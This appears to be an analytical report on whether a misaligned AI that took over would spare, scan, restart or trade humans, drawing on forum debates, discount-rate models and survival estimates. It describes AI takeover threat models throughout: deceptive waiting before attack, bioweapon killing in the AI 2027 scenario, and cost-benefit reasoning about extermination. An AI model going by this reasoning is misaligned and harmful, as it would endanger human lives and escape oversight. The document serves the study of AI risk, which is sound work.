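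An AI that values only the existence of humans would not save everyone just because doing so took little time and few resources. Once it had enough people, more would be worth almost nothing to it, and even a third of a millisecond's delay to save them would be too much. But if it also cared faintly about individual people, it would save everyone as long as each was worth more to it than about two parts in 10²¹ of its resources. People who want pandas to survive as a species usually also object to killing individual pandas, and an AI that picked up one of these attitudes from humans might well pick up the other. An AI would deliberately keep just a few thousand people only if it wanted humans to exist but cared almost nothing about individual people.

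The argument is weaker if extra people are a burden in other ways. Each second of delay could set an AI back far more if it were racing rival AIs. An AI that feared a revolt would see every additional person as a risk, and one that wanted a particular kind of human might prefer not to keep people who didn't fit.

Even if the first survivors were few, their number could grow. A population of 10,000 growing at one per cent a year would reach eight billion in less than 1,400 years, and by then the AI could support them with a negligible share of its resources. If the population stayed at a few thousand for that long, it would most likely be because the AI wanted to keep it small.

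## Discount rates, timing and restarting humans later

The estimates of delay so far assume a patient AI, which loses by waiting a month only because some galaxies move out of reach. An impatient AI, which values the near future more than the distant future, also loses because everything it hopes to gain arrives a month later. Even mild impatience can make this second loss much larger than the first.

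### What impatience adds to the price

Suppose an AI discounts the future at a steady rate of r a year. If sparing people makes its whole expansion start Δ years late, it loses the fraction

1 − e^(−rΔ)

of everything it stood to gain. At 1 per cent a year, which is lower than the rates governments commonly use to assess public projects, a month's delay costs about 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one part in 1,200. The galaxies that drop out of reach in the same month are only one part in 60 to 80 billion of the total, so the discounting matters at least 50 million times as much.

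A far lower discount rate is enough to outweigh an AI's slight care for humans. At 0.0012 per cent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of a benefit by a millionth. An AI with that rate would value a benefit 58,000 years away at half as much as the same benefit today, which few people would call impatient. For a month's delay to reduce the value by less than a billionth, the AI would have to value a benefit 58 million years away at more than half as much as the same benefit today.

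| Discount rate per year | Time for a benefit to lose half its value | Lost by waiting a month | Lost during a ten-year takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | One part in a million | 0.012% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | One part in 12,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 69 years | One part in 1,200 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 7 years | One part in 120 | 63% |

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt accepts that slight care could fail to protect humans if a month's delay made an AI lose much more than a millionth of what it values. He adds that several kinds of preference could have this effect without looking much like impatience. He gives no examples, but wanting to avoid destruction could be one. If an AI expected a 1 per cent chance each year of a fatal accident or attack until it had spread to other stars, it would treat a delay much as if it discounted the future at 1 per cent a year. An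 AI that preferred resources near the Earth would care less about distant galaxies and more about whatever people were using.

An impatient AI would also place less value on expanding into space. If it discounted future gains at 1 per cent a year and its ships travelled at almost the speed of light, about 99 per cent of its discounted gains would come in the first 1,000 years, from roughly the ten million stars nearest the Sun. The 20 billion galaxies within reach would hardly affect its decision.

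### Whether an impatient AI would take over

Greenblatt thinks that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely in the first place. An AI has less reason to seize power if much of the value will have gone by the time it succeeds. It is also more likely to accept a deal with humans. Suppose a takeover would need ten years and have a 60 per cent chance of success. A patient AI would want at least 60 per cent of the prize in return for not trying. An AI that discounted at 10 per cent a year would settle for much less, if it could have its share at once:

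0.6 × e^(−0.1 × 10) ≈ 0.22

This argument works well for very impatient AIs, but not for mildly impatient ones. An AI that discounts at 1 per cent a year loses less than a tenth of the prize during a ten-year takeover, which would hardly deter it. But if it cared about people at the level of a millionth, a month's delay once it was in power would lose it about 800 times as much as it would accept for their sake. If its discount rate were anywhere between about a thousandth of a per cent and a few per cent a year, an AI might still want to take over and yet not think people worth a month's wait.

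Patience makes an AI more dangerous before a takeover. *Extinction Attacks*, a blog post about the drawbacks of mass killing as an AI's strategy, describes an AI that behaves helpfully for decades, makes sure that each new model shares its goals, and acts only when people have handed over enough power. The post points out that an AI that waits or makes a deal can still attack later. This strategy suits patient AIs, because an AI that discounted at 10 per cent a year would value a prize 30 years away at only 5 per cent of its immediate value. The AIs best able to take over by waiting would therefore also lose the least by sparing people afterwards.

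### Why records can wait and people cannot

A patient AI that cares only that humans exist has little reason to care when they exist, and keeping them alive takes the largest share of its resources at the beginning. Eight billion human bodies use about 4 per cent as much power as all of today's industry, but only two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. One forum commenter guessed that the advantage of killing people might be very large during an AI's takeover and still large while it built its Dyson swarm. It would then fall to about 10⁻¹², and to something like 10⁻³⁵ once the AI had spread across the galaxy.

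In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov also places the remaining risk of extinction early, in the transitional period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. He warns that this period might last longer than people usually expect.

A patient AI can preserve a minor preference during a race by waiting to act on it until its resources are secure. It can store genomes or brain scans until then, but people on an overheating planet would not survive the wait.

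*Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar prediction. Its writer works mainly for the organisation that Yudkowsky founded, and Nectome, a company that preserves the bodies and brains of the dead, paid for the essay. The writer thinks an AI might keep parts of the Earth in its own version of a zoo, museum or library, but would find it "vastly more tempting" to make the archive and then tear the planet apart than to go slowly.

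The essay's reason is that more than one star drops out of reach every second, from a total of about 40 quintillion. At one star a second, a year's delay would lose less than a trillionth of the total. Ord's estimate of the loss is much higher, but even on his figures it takes several years to lose a billionth. A patient AI with share-based care might therefore not be tempted at all, though the temptation is much stronger for an AI with comparison-based care.

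The writer also estimates, conservatively, that if humans filled the stars with habitats, starting one second sooner would allow ten trillion more people to be born. If expanding quickly carried no risk, this would be a reason for humans to do it. But an AI that gave future humans the same weight as living ones could use the estimate to justify killing all eight billion people now alive if that let expansion start a thousandth of a second sooner, because more than eight billion extra people would then be born. Such an AI would care a great deal about humans and still have no reason to spare anyone now alive.

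Another forum commenter compared humans to the bacteria that people wipe off a kitchen counter. The commenter argued that people lose nothing by killing the bacteria if they can rediscover anything useful about them later, and that an AI could likewise kill everyone and keep a few yottabytes of genomes and brain connections in cold storage. The estimate is reasonable. A yottabyte is a trillion trillion bytes, and at Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 100 terabytes per brain, storing everyone alive would take 0.8 yottabytes.

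### Sparing compared with restarting

A simple model, which is this report's own, shows when an AI would prefer to restart humanity. The AI can spare people, let them die and restart humans T years later, or do neither. Sparing people is worth

v − c_s

to the AI, and restarting humans is worth

q·v·e^(−rT) − c_r

If the AI neither spares nor restarts humans, the outcome is worth zero to it. Here v is the value the AI places on humans, c_s is what it gives up to spare them, and c_r is what it gives up to restart them, all as fractions of everything it stands to gain. The number q measures how fully restarted humans count as what the AI cares about. It is 1 if they are just as good as the people who died, and 0 if they don't count at all.

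Take a perfectly patient AI, with r = 0, that counts restarted humans for half as much, so that q = 0.5. For the costs, we can use Greenblatt's guesses from earlier: a billionth for a habitable Earth and a trillionth for uploads. Restarting is better than doing nothing if

0.5v > 10⁻¹², or v > 2 × 10⁻¹²

and it is better than sparing people if

0.5v − 10⁻¹² > v − 10⁻⁹, or v < 2 × 10⁻⁹ (approximately)

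So the AI restarts humans if the value it places on them is between about two trillionths and two billionths. If it values them less, it lets them die out for good, and if it values them more, it spares them. The table shows how the result changes with q.

| How far restarted humans count (q) | The AI restarts humans if v is | It spares people if v is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Above 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | Between 2 × 10⁻¹² and 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Above 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
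| 0.99 | Between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁷ | Above 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | Above 10⁻¹² | Never |

In the last row, v is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. Such an AI lets everyone die and restarts humanity later because that takes fewer resources, however much it values humans. Caring more would protect the people already alive only if the AI saw some difference between them and their replacements.

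At lower values of q, the option of restarting mostly replaces extinction. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that v could be anything from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³, with each factor of ten equally likely. If restarting is impossible, the AI spares people half the time and lets them die out the other half. If it can restart them and q is 0.5, it does so 25 per cent of the time. In nine-tenths of those cases it would otherwise have let humanity die out, and in the other tenth it would have spared everyone. If q is 0.99, the AI restarts humans 42 per cent of the time, and in two-fifths of those cases it would otherwise have spared them.

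Discounting makes an AI lose more from the delay needed to spare people, and it makes humans who return later worth less to it. Suppose an AI discounts at 1 per cent a year, sparing people would take a month, and storing enough records for a restart would take an hour. With q = 0.5, it would consider a restart only if it could bring humans back within about 590 years. Even for a restart after 100 years, it would have to value humans at more than six millionths. An AI this impatient that values humans at only a billionth would therefore neither spare them nor prepare for a restart.

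### How long it takes to record everyone

The worked example assumes that a restart takes a thousandth of the resources needed to spare people. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was surprised that the difference was so small, because keeping people alive for generations seemed far more demanding than storing them frozen and perhaps never waking them.

Greenblatt, who considers upkeep negligible, replied that a patient AI would mainly lose time, whether it uploaded people or kept them physically alive. To upload them, it would have to round them up and scan them before they died. To keep them physically alive, it would have to round them up and put them in shelters, or avoid boiling the oceans. He thought both delays were small and roughly comparable. The commenter came to agree that the initial delay was the main question.

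This changes the result of the model. For a patient AI, restarting can be the best option only if

q > c_r ÷ c_s

If scanning everyone's brain takes half as long as sheltering them, an AI with q = 0.5 never chooses to restart them. If the two take equally long, an AI never chooses a restart unless it prefers the restarted humans, since it might as well spend the same time building shelters.

Greenblatt's reply is hard to reconcile with his own guess that uploads might take only a trillionth of an AI's resources. That is equivalent to a delay of about two days, in which the AI would have to scan 46,000 people every second. Scanning could be somewhat faster than sheltering, because machines could go to people's homes, whereas shelters have to be built and people have to travel to them. But a thousandfold difference seems very unlikely if the AI has to reach the same eight billion people either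 way.

Restarting humanity takes far fewer resources if the AI doesn't need to record everyone. It could scan a few thousand people, or use genomes that humans have already sequenced. UK Biobank, a British medical research project, has sequenced the complete genomes of about half a million volunteers, more than ten times the largest estimate of how many founders a new population would need. An AI that controlled the world's computers could copy those files without delaying its expansion.

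But then almost everyone is lost, and a restart from genomes wouldn't bring anyone back. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* considers whether an AI could rebuild people from videos, letters and other people's memories. The writer thinks it might produce someone who believed he was the writer's grandfather, and that the writer couldn't tell the difference, but that this person would still be only a "shallow facsimile".

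So a restart is much easier than sparing people only if it doesn't bring most of them back. An AI that cared about the people now alive would see little value in such a restart (q close to 0), while an AI that cared only about humanity's existence might value it about as much as sparing people (q close to 1). Only the second AI would be likely to choose it.

### The brain scans in *AI 2027*

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the race to build AI continues, and an AI called Consensus-1 kills everyone and keeps records of them. It waits unusually long before turning on humans, who meanwhile enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. By early 2030, its factories have filled their special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. It builds around people for about three months, then finds them too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread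 silently until it triggers them with a chemical spray.

Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". Five years later, the AI, Consensus-1, has revived no one. The scans are stored in a memory bank with the genomes of the Earth's plants and animals. Consensus-1 has instead bred human-like creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like offices, read reports on what the AI is doing and approve of all of it.

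The scenario describes this part as guesswork, and many other branches were considered. It still illustrates how an AI could keep a complete archive of humanity without helping anyone. The approving creatures satisfy some of the drives the AI picked up in training, so it has less need of the people in the archive.

Recent work on brain preservation suggests that the scanning would have to be very fast. Future Timeline (2026) reports on a study of pig brains by Nectome founder Aurelia Song and colleagues, who found that they had to begin preservation within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest to keep the brain's structure intact. When they did, electron microscopes showed clearly defined synapses, and the researchers could trace individual nerve fibres. This suggests that most of the brain's wiring had survived.

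If humans have a similar limit, an AI couldn't kill everyone and then take its time collecting the brains. Suppose people died at a steady rate over six hours, and preserving each brain took one robot ten minutes. The AI would need more than 220 million robots, all within a few minutes' travel of the dying people. In the scenario, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028 and is still growing fast, so Consensus-1 might have enough by the middle of 2030. If the deaths were spread over a month, fewer than two million robots could do the work, but that delay is as long as Greenblatt thinks the AI would need to put everyone in shelters.

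The 14-minute limit applies to a method that pumps preservatives through the blood vessels. A superintelligence might find a way to read a brain that had already begun to decay, or scan people while they were still alive. Either would make the scans in *AI 2027* more plausible.

### Scans that never run

Greenblatt thinks an AI with any motive to run its stored scans would do so, and the small amount of energy required supports this view. If each emulation used 20 watts, as a brain does, emulating everyone alive would take about four parts in 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output. An AI that had already delayed its expansion by days or weeks for the sake of the people it scanned would be very unlikely to withhold that energy from them.

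The argument is much weaker if the AI made the scans for another reason, such as research or later sale, because it might then want to own them without ever running them. Humans treat some archives this way. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway holds more than a million seed samples, and nearly all of them have stayed frozen since they arrived. The first withdrawal came in 2015, after the war in Syria cut a research centre off from its seed collection.

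A patient AI also has no strong reason to run the scans on any particular date. With a discount rate of zero, it loses almost nothing by waiting another thousand years, and the same will be true a thousand years later. The person in the scan wouldn't notice the wait, but the longer it lasted, the more likely it would be that the AI lost the file or stopped caring about it. If the chance of this were 1 per cent every thousand years, a scan would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

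This makes it hard to apply Greenblatt's 300-year limit for extinction. If all the scans were still paused in year 300, nobody could tell then whether humanity had died out, because the answer would depend on whether the AI ran them later, say in year 1,000.

The commenter who had been surprised by Greenblatt's figures thought a slightly kind AI might upload people without asking, believing it knew what they would want after thinking about it for a month.

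Greenblatt thought a kind AI would more naturally avoid uploading people who saw it as death unless it had no better option, since keeping them physically alive would take little more. This is convincing if the AI is kind enough to care what people think of its plan, but an AI that wants only a complete set of humans has no reason to ask them.

### Preserving brains before a takeover

People could also make the records themselves, before any takeover. In *Less Dead* (2026), Song announced that Nectome had developed a way to preserve a whole human body, including the brain, so that future technology might revive the person. Song says the method preserves every synapse in enough detail to retain long-term memories. The body can stay at room temperature for a funeral, and would then remain stable for hundreds of years if kept cold.

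The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who supports brain preservation, hopes that it would reduce the pressure to build superintelligence quickly. The Cryonics Society, which calls his argument speculative commentary, summarises it as saying that society would have less reason to rush towards dangerous AI in search of cures if dying people had a plausible way to reach the medicine of the future. He cites surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40 per cent that memories could survive in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median probability of 25 per cent that someone could eventually revive the patient.

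*Planning for preservation in the age of AI* suggests that preservation might also help if an AI takes over. Preserved people need little upkeep and contain information that exists nowhere else. The writer compares them to a great-grandmother's notes, which a very rich person would rather store safely than burn for fuel. An AI might keep them for a very long time and then revive them for some purpose of its own. The writer has little hope of this, and accepts that an AI that destroys humanity completely will destroy the preserved people too.

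One doubter in the forum discussions raised more practical problems, pointing out that no one has yet revived even a frozen mouse and saying they expected power cuts during the upheaval that AI might bring. The company Nectome has a partial answer to the problem of power cuts. Traditional cryonics needs a constant supply of liquid nitrogen, but Nectome's chemically preserved bodies can be kept in naturally cold places, such as Arctic permafrost. If an AI's factories heated the planet by 50°C, however, the permafrost would melt, and the bodies would last only if the AI knew about them and chose to move them.

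Preservation also does little for people who are alive when an AI takes over. Nectome's procedure has to start within minutes after legal death, so it works best when people know roughly when they will die. If a sudden attack killed people, only the AI could preserve them. People already in storage would be better off, because the AI could keep them without slowing down.

The number of people in storage could still become significant. About 60 million people die each year. If one in a thousand of them chose preservation, 600,000 people would be in storage after ten years. An AI that cared a little about individuals might eventually revive them all. But an AI that wanted only to keep humanity in existence could see them as all the humans it needed, and they would have memories and a culture that genomes can't provide. In the model, preserved people would raise q and lower c_r, and both changes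 would make the AI more willing to let the living die. The effect would probably be small, because an AI could already restart humanity from existing genomes.

Some people might not want an AI to revive them. Nectome lets its clients decide in advance which world events would make staying in storage too risky, and it will cremate them on request to keep their remains from a hostile AI. Its staff would have to cremate them before the AI gained control of the building.

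## Keeping humans in order to trade them

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if it expected to get more in return from someone else than it lost by slowing down. The proposed trading partners are aliens the AI meets later, simulators who are secretly testing it, and humans in other versions of history where AI went well. Greenblatt gives somewhat more weight to trade than to the AI's own kindness as a reason people might survive.

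### Aliens at the border

Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI might store brain scans of humans to sell to aliens. To do this, it would have to believe that aliens are within its reach and that some of them would want humans, out of kindness or curiosity. The aliens could pay in stars or materials where the two civilisations met, and the AI could check the payment before handing over the scans.

An AI that kept humans in order to trade them might have to wait a very long time for a buyer. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a forum post that defends the hope of rescue through trade, David Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have taken the Earth. Even if both sides set out now at almost the speed of light, they would not meet for 50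 million years. An AI that discounted the future at 0.001% a year would value a payment that far off at practically nothing.

A perfectly patient AI would compare what it could expect to get for the scans with what it would lose through delay. Suppose that scanning all eight billion people delayed it by two days, losing it about a fiftieth of a galaxy, and that it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a buyer. Scanning everyone would then be worthwhile only if it expected a buyer to give at least 20 galaxies or so for the collection. But it could scan a few thousand people without any delay, and a curious buyer might not want more.

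### Simulators who reward mercy

Christiano suggested another way an AI could be rewarded for sparing humans in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. Humans want to survive, so those who kept control of their future could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give real resources to the ones that behave kindly. Matolcsi, who traces the idea to a message-board post from 2007, turned it into a detailed proposal.

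If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, Matolcsi wants it to spend a small part of its wealth simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over. To pass the simulators' test, an AI that seized power inside one would have to prevent anyone from building a rival, leave people alone, and rewrite itself so that neither it nor its successors could ever harm them. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed people, or that tried to find out whether its world was real before rewriting itself in this way, could expect at most a server to run on.

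An AI that has just taken over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is taking this test. Let p be the chance that it is. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability p, and otherwise gives up one planet, the Earth. Sparing them is the better choice if

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

So a 9 per cent chance of being in a simulation would be enough.

This leaves out the delay, which matters far more than the Earth. A month's delay puts about 25 billion stars out of reach, and ten planets would not make up for that. Matolcsi recognises this and says the simulators should raise their offer. He estimates that an AI that waited a year would lose at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach, even if aliens took territory in the meantime. He thinks people would readily give up one part in ten million to save their families. That is ten times the loss, so if the simulators' universe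 is as large as the AI's, the AI again needs a chance of only one in 11.

Soares sees no particular reason to think simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans, since they might be looking for something else. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a species that survived this moment are the most obvious people to simulate it. He says he published the proposal mainly so that a future AI would read it and learn that some humans really want to carry it out.

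Soares also thinks that a superintelligence would be very hard to fool about whether its world was real. The proposal tries to avoid this problem by having the AI permanently give up its ability to harm anyone while it is still too young to know. But a young AI might refuse to give up a planet it can see in return for a reward from simulators that may not exist, and Matolcsi lists this among the ways his plan could fail.

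Soares's main objection is that the simulations add nothing. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of reality will care about the total number of paperclips, not how many copies of itself are being simulated. It would value ten planets for each of a million simulated AIs no more than ten million planets for one AI whose behaviour the humans had predicted correctly. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that reasons this consistently. He would still run the simulations, because the first AI to take over might think more like a human and be influenced by the probability that it is in a simulation.

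### Humans in luckier branches

Without the simulations, the proposal becomes acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches that are all real but cannot contact one another. Humans in some branches may have solved alignment. Those humans could use part of their universe to make paperclips, or whatever else the AIs in other branches want, on condition that those AIs spare the humans in their own branches.

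The AI would have to believe that these humans exist, that they can predict what it will do, and that they will keep their side of the bargain. It would also have to care about paperclips in a universe it will never see. An AI that wanted only to protect itself, or to make paperclips nearby, would gain nothing from the trade.

Suppose humans control a share s of the branches and AIs control a share u. If the humans spend a fraction y of their resources on the deal, and each AI gives up a fraction f, the AIs come out ahead if

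s × y > u × f

For a month's delay, f is about one part in 70 billion. The table shows how much the surviving humans would have to give up if AIs had taken over in every other branch.

| Branches where humans keep control | What they must pay for a month's delay in all the others |
|---|---|
| One in two | One part in 70 billion of their resources |
| One in 100 | One part in 700 million |
| One in a million | One part in 70,000 |
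| One in a billion | One part in 70 |
| One in 70 billion | Everything |

Soares distinguishes our uncertainty about whether humanity will survive from the fraction of branches in which it does. An engineer who gives a bridge an even chance of holding expects either nearly all the lorries to cross or nearly none, and doesn't know which. Humanity may likewise survive in almost every branch or in almost none, so the fair chance of survival that many people give it doesn't establish that we are near the top of the table.

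He uses the example of a doomed world that only 75 lucky coin tosses in a row could have saved. The survivors would then be so rare that everything they had couldn't buy a single star for everyone else. The deal fails well before 75 tosses, because 36 are enough to reach the bottom row of the table.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt doubt that survivors could be so rare. Over a few decades, chance affects who is conceived, who falls ill and whether a war stops chip production. They argue that if Soares's work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, and chance decided whether he was born, then survival must be far more common than 75 coin tosses would imply. This is a good reply to the figure of 75, but it doesn't make the trade viable. If only one branch in ten billion survived, the survivors would have to give up a seventh of everything they owned to buy the others a month.

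Soares agreed that branches that split off 50 years ago could have many more survivors, since different people would have been born. But those survivors would be more distant from us, and would have many more lost worlds to save and less reason to care about ours.

They might not want to keep the promise at all, because it matters most to people who are afraid of dying, and they would have to keep it after the danger had passed. One commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend all the money he earns as an adult on comics and action figures. Matolcsi thought the adult probably would keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on them. A strict utilitarian would still object that ten planets full of happy people are worth more than one, wherever they are.

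Greenblatt suggested widening the deal into a kind of insurance among species that don't yet know whether they will survive their own AIs. He imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of an AI takeover. If they all promise that any survivor will trade some of its resources to save the others, a species dies only if AIs take over all three planets, and its risk falls from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

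Soares replied that a competent species would know it was competent and decline to join, just as healthy people do not share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that everyone would want to sign up at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. The argument depends on whether a species would honour a bargain that it would have made before knowing how competent it was, and nobody knows how common such species are. The insurance would also be worth much less if species tend to fail for the same reasons.

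Matolcsi offered to bet on the dispute and let a panel of judges decide. While the two were working out the terms, Soares withdrew one objection, that survivors could not tell civilisations that had really died from the countless ones that might have existed. The survivors could wait until they found a real civilisation nearby that was about to lose control of its AI. But Soares thinks this turns the deal back into a sale to local aliens. He accepts that some of these aliens might buy humans to honour such a bargain, but expects many to do so for strange reasons of their own.

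### Scans or living people

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI hoping to trade would do best to store people as scans, because it could sell them to "the widest variety of beings" and get a better price with more bidders. Kind buyers could run the scans and rebuild the solar system around them. Curious buyers might prefer untouched copies to the descendants of people who had spent millions of years in a cramped habitat. The AI would lose only the few customers who required human life to have continued without a break.

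Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that most humans consider about as bad as death. He expects buyers to trade mainly because they want people to have the lives those people would choose, and keeping people physically alive would take the AI little more effort than scanning them. Matolcsi himself would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone on Earth but no more than two to one that killed them and ran them as uploads, which fits Greenblatt's expectation.

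The commenter still thought that aliens could want so many different things that their wishes were unlikely to match those of people now alive, and that some aliens might want to harm humans. Greenblatt mentioned that someone could hold humans hostage and threaten to hurt them to extract payment from those who care, and that this would probably be worse than death.

The wider market for scans gives an AI a reason to scan people but not to kill them, since it could scan them and leave them alive. Killing them would save only the extra time needed to shelter them. That might be very little if the AI had to scan everyone anyway, or the whole month if a few thousand scans would satisfy its other customers. In the second case, an AI that saw a 1 per cent chance of meeting a buyer who insisted on everyone being alive would want that buyer to pay nearly 30 galaxies.

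The form an AI chose would depend partly on who it expected to pay. Soares notes that distant rescuers who are content with copies could simulate the people without paying the AI. So the humans in other branches who did pay would mostly want the original people to live. Aliens at the border are more likely to need the scans, because they would have no other record of the people scanned.

### Why buyers might get only a few survivors

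Matolcsi would also pay two planets for any human population that the AI left alive in freedom, however small. This is generous to the survivors, but it could tempt an AI to save only a few people. Suppose that saving everyone costs the AI an amount C and saving a few thousand costs it almost nothing. If buyers offer P for everyone and a fifth of that for a small group, the AI saves everyone only if

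P − C > P/5, or P > 1.25C

If buyers offer any less, the AI keeps the small group and takes the smaller payment. Buyers who refused to pay for a small group could save everyone by offering anything above C. But if they underestimated C and offered too little, the AI would let everyone die.

Curious buyers make this worse, because they have little use for eight billion examples of one species. The AI can also sell the same scan repeatedly, which it can't do with a living person. It could supply a whole market of collectors with scans of a few thousand brains, and would need the rest of humanity only if some buyers cared about each person.

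### Whether the AI would think of trade in time

Like an AI's slight care for humans, these payments would do little to prevent killing during a takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every person the AI killed, but he accepts that a better chance of controlling the universe would matter far more to the AI than the lost reward.

The AI might also have to decide before it understood the offer. One commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that sparing people is hardest during and just after the takeover, when the AI may still be poor at predicting what distant humans or aliens would do. If its early choices don't depend on what these trading partners would offer, the partners have no reason to offer anything for them. Greenblatt is more hopeful that trade could prevent the deaths from industrial expansion, because these come later. He thinks the AIs in *AI 2027* could probably have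 worked out such trades before they killed anyone.

An AI that was unsure whether anyone would trade for humans could keep them alive for now, since it can always kill them later but may not be able to bring them back. Another commenter suggested that it might spare everyone until it was clever enough to judge whether the trade was real, and kill them then if it wasn't. By that time, keeping people alive would use almost none of its resources. But an AI that didn't care about humans would still want something in return, and if it became certain that nobody would trade for them, it would have no reason to use even that little on them.

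## Estimates of how many would survive, and how much the difference matters

Several people have guessed how many humans would survive an AI takeover. Their guesses reflect how much weight they give to conflict, an AI's slight care for humans, and trade. Some also imply a probability that a remnant population would survive.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the most detailed estimate. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent. He adds up three causes of death: industrial expansion, AIs that want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and the takeover itself.

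For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small reason to keep humans alive. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small reason isn't enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. The chance that people have this protection and that it works is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 per cent. He adjusts this upwards because he sees a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping humans alive, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, which includes a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

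| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that expansion has not already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he thinks about 35 per cent of people would die, so the expected share of deaths is

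0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't explain the 35 per cent, but it roughly follows from his other figures. They imply that when humanity survives, on average about 16 per cent of people die from the AI's expansion, about 21 per cent from the takeover, and perhaps 3 per cent because the AI wants to kill them. If these causes are independent, together they kill about 36 per cent.

One commenter thought the figure for the takeover itself was too low, because an AI with enough working robots could start a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter accepted that their information was out of date.

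The estimate depends most on the first number, the 85 per cent chance that the AIs have some reason to spare people. When a commenter asked how this broke down, Greenblatt suggested 60 per cent trade and 40 per cent intrinsic care, but said he wasn't sure. He later put the chance of sufficient intrinsic care at 35 per cent. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide a similar incentive, as long as the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome.

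If those two chances were independent, there would be an 84 per cent chance of at least one reason existing, almost exactly his original figure. But Greenblatt agrees that they are linked. If humans turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing strangers, he would expect less kindness from AIs and fewer buyers.

The result is very different for anyone who dismisses trade and counts only the 35 per cent chance of intrinsic care. With the same 20 per cent chance that this care isn't enough, expansion would have a 72 per cent chance of killing most people. The reader who compared lives with stars put the chance of any reason to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which raises the chance of most people dying to about 90 per cent. So Greenblatt and this reader could agree about physics, industry and war and still disagree about whether most people would live.

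Greenblatt has also become less hopeful. In the same later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25 to perhaps 35 per cent, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction from 15 to perhaps 25 per cent. If his other figures stay the same, the total chance of extinction rises to about a third and the expected share of people who die to nearly 60 per cent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

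### The implied chance of a remnant

Greenblatt's notes give no separate figure for a small surviving population, but an earlier guess of his does imply one. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people. If it did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that it would kill literally everyone. The chance of a remnant smaller than 1 per cent of humanity was therefore

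0.50 × (1 − 2/3) ≈ 0.17

He soon lowered the 50 per cent to about a third. In an edit to the comment, he lowered it again to 20 per cent and gave a 40 per cent chance that the AI kills more than half of humanity. He didn't say whether the two-thirds still applied. If it did, the chance of a remnant would fall to about 7 per cent.

These figures use a narrower definition of killing than his 2025 notes do. They don't count it as killing if an AI preserves everyone's brains and revives them later, or if it lets people live out a normal lifespan and then lets humanity end. Under the first exception, reviving everyone would count as survival even after a thousand years in storage.

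The estimates in the 2025 notes allow a smaller chance of a remnant. Greenblatt gives a 10 per cent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people but not everyone, and says these cases add about 7 percentage points to expected deaths. So on average about 70 per cent of people die in these cases and 30 per cent, or 2.4 billion, survive. If "a high fraction" means at least half, no more than about four in ten of these cases could leave fewer than 1 per cent alive, because otherwise the average share who die would exceed 70 per cent. The chance that expansion leaves a remnant is therefore about 4 per cent or less. AIs that want to kill or alter people could add up to 4 percentage points, and the takeover itself could also add some.

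A group of survivors smaller than 1 per cent of humanity could still number nearly 80 million people, about the population of Germany. Most of the 17 per cent might therefore be cases where millions survive a plague or a war in remote places. An AI deliberately keeping 10,000 people alive is only one possibility.

Another forum writer, who disagrees with Greenblatt's numbers, thinks AI would kill either very few people or nearly all of them. The writer compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. The writer also expects that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

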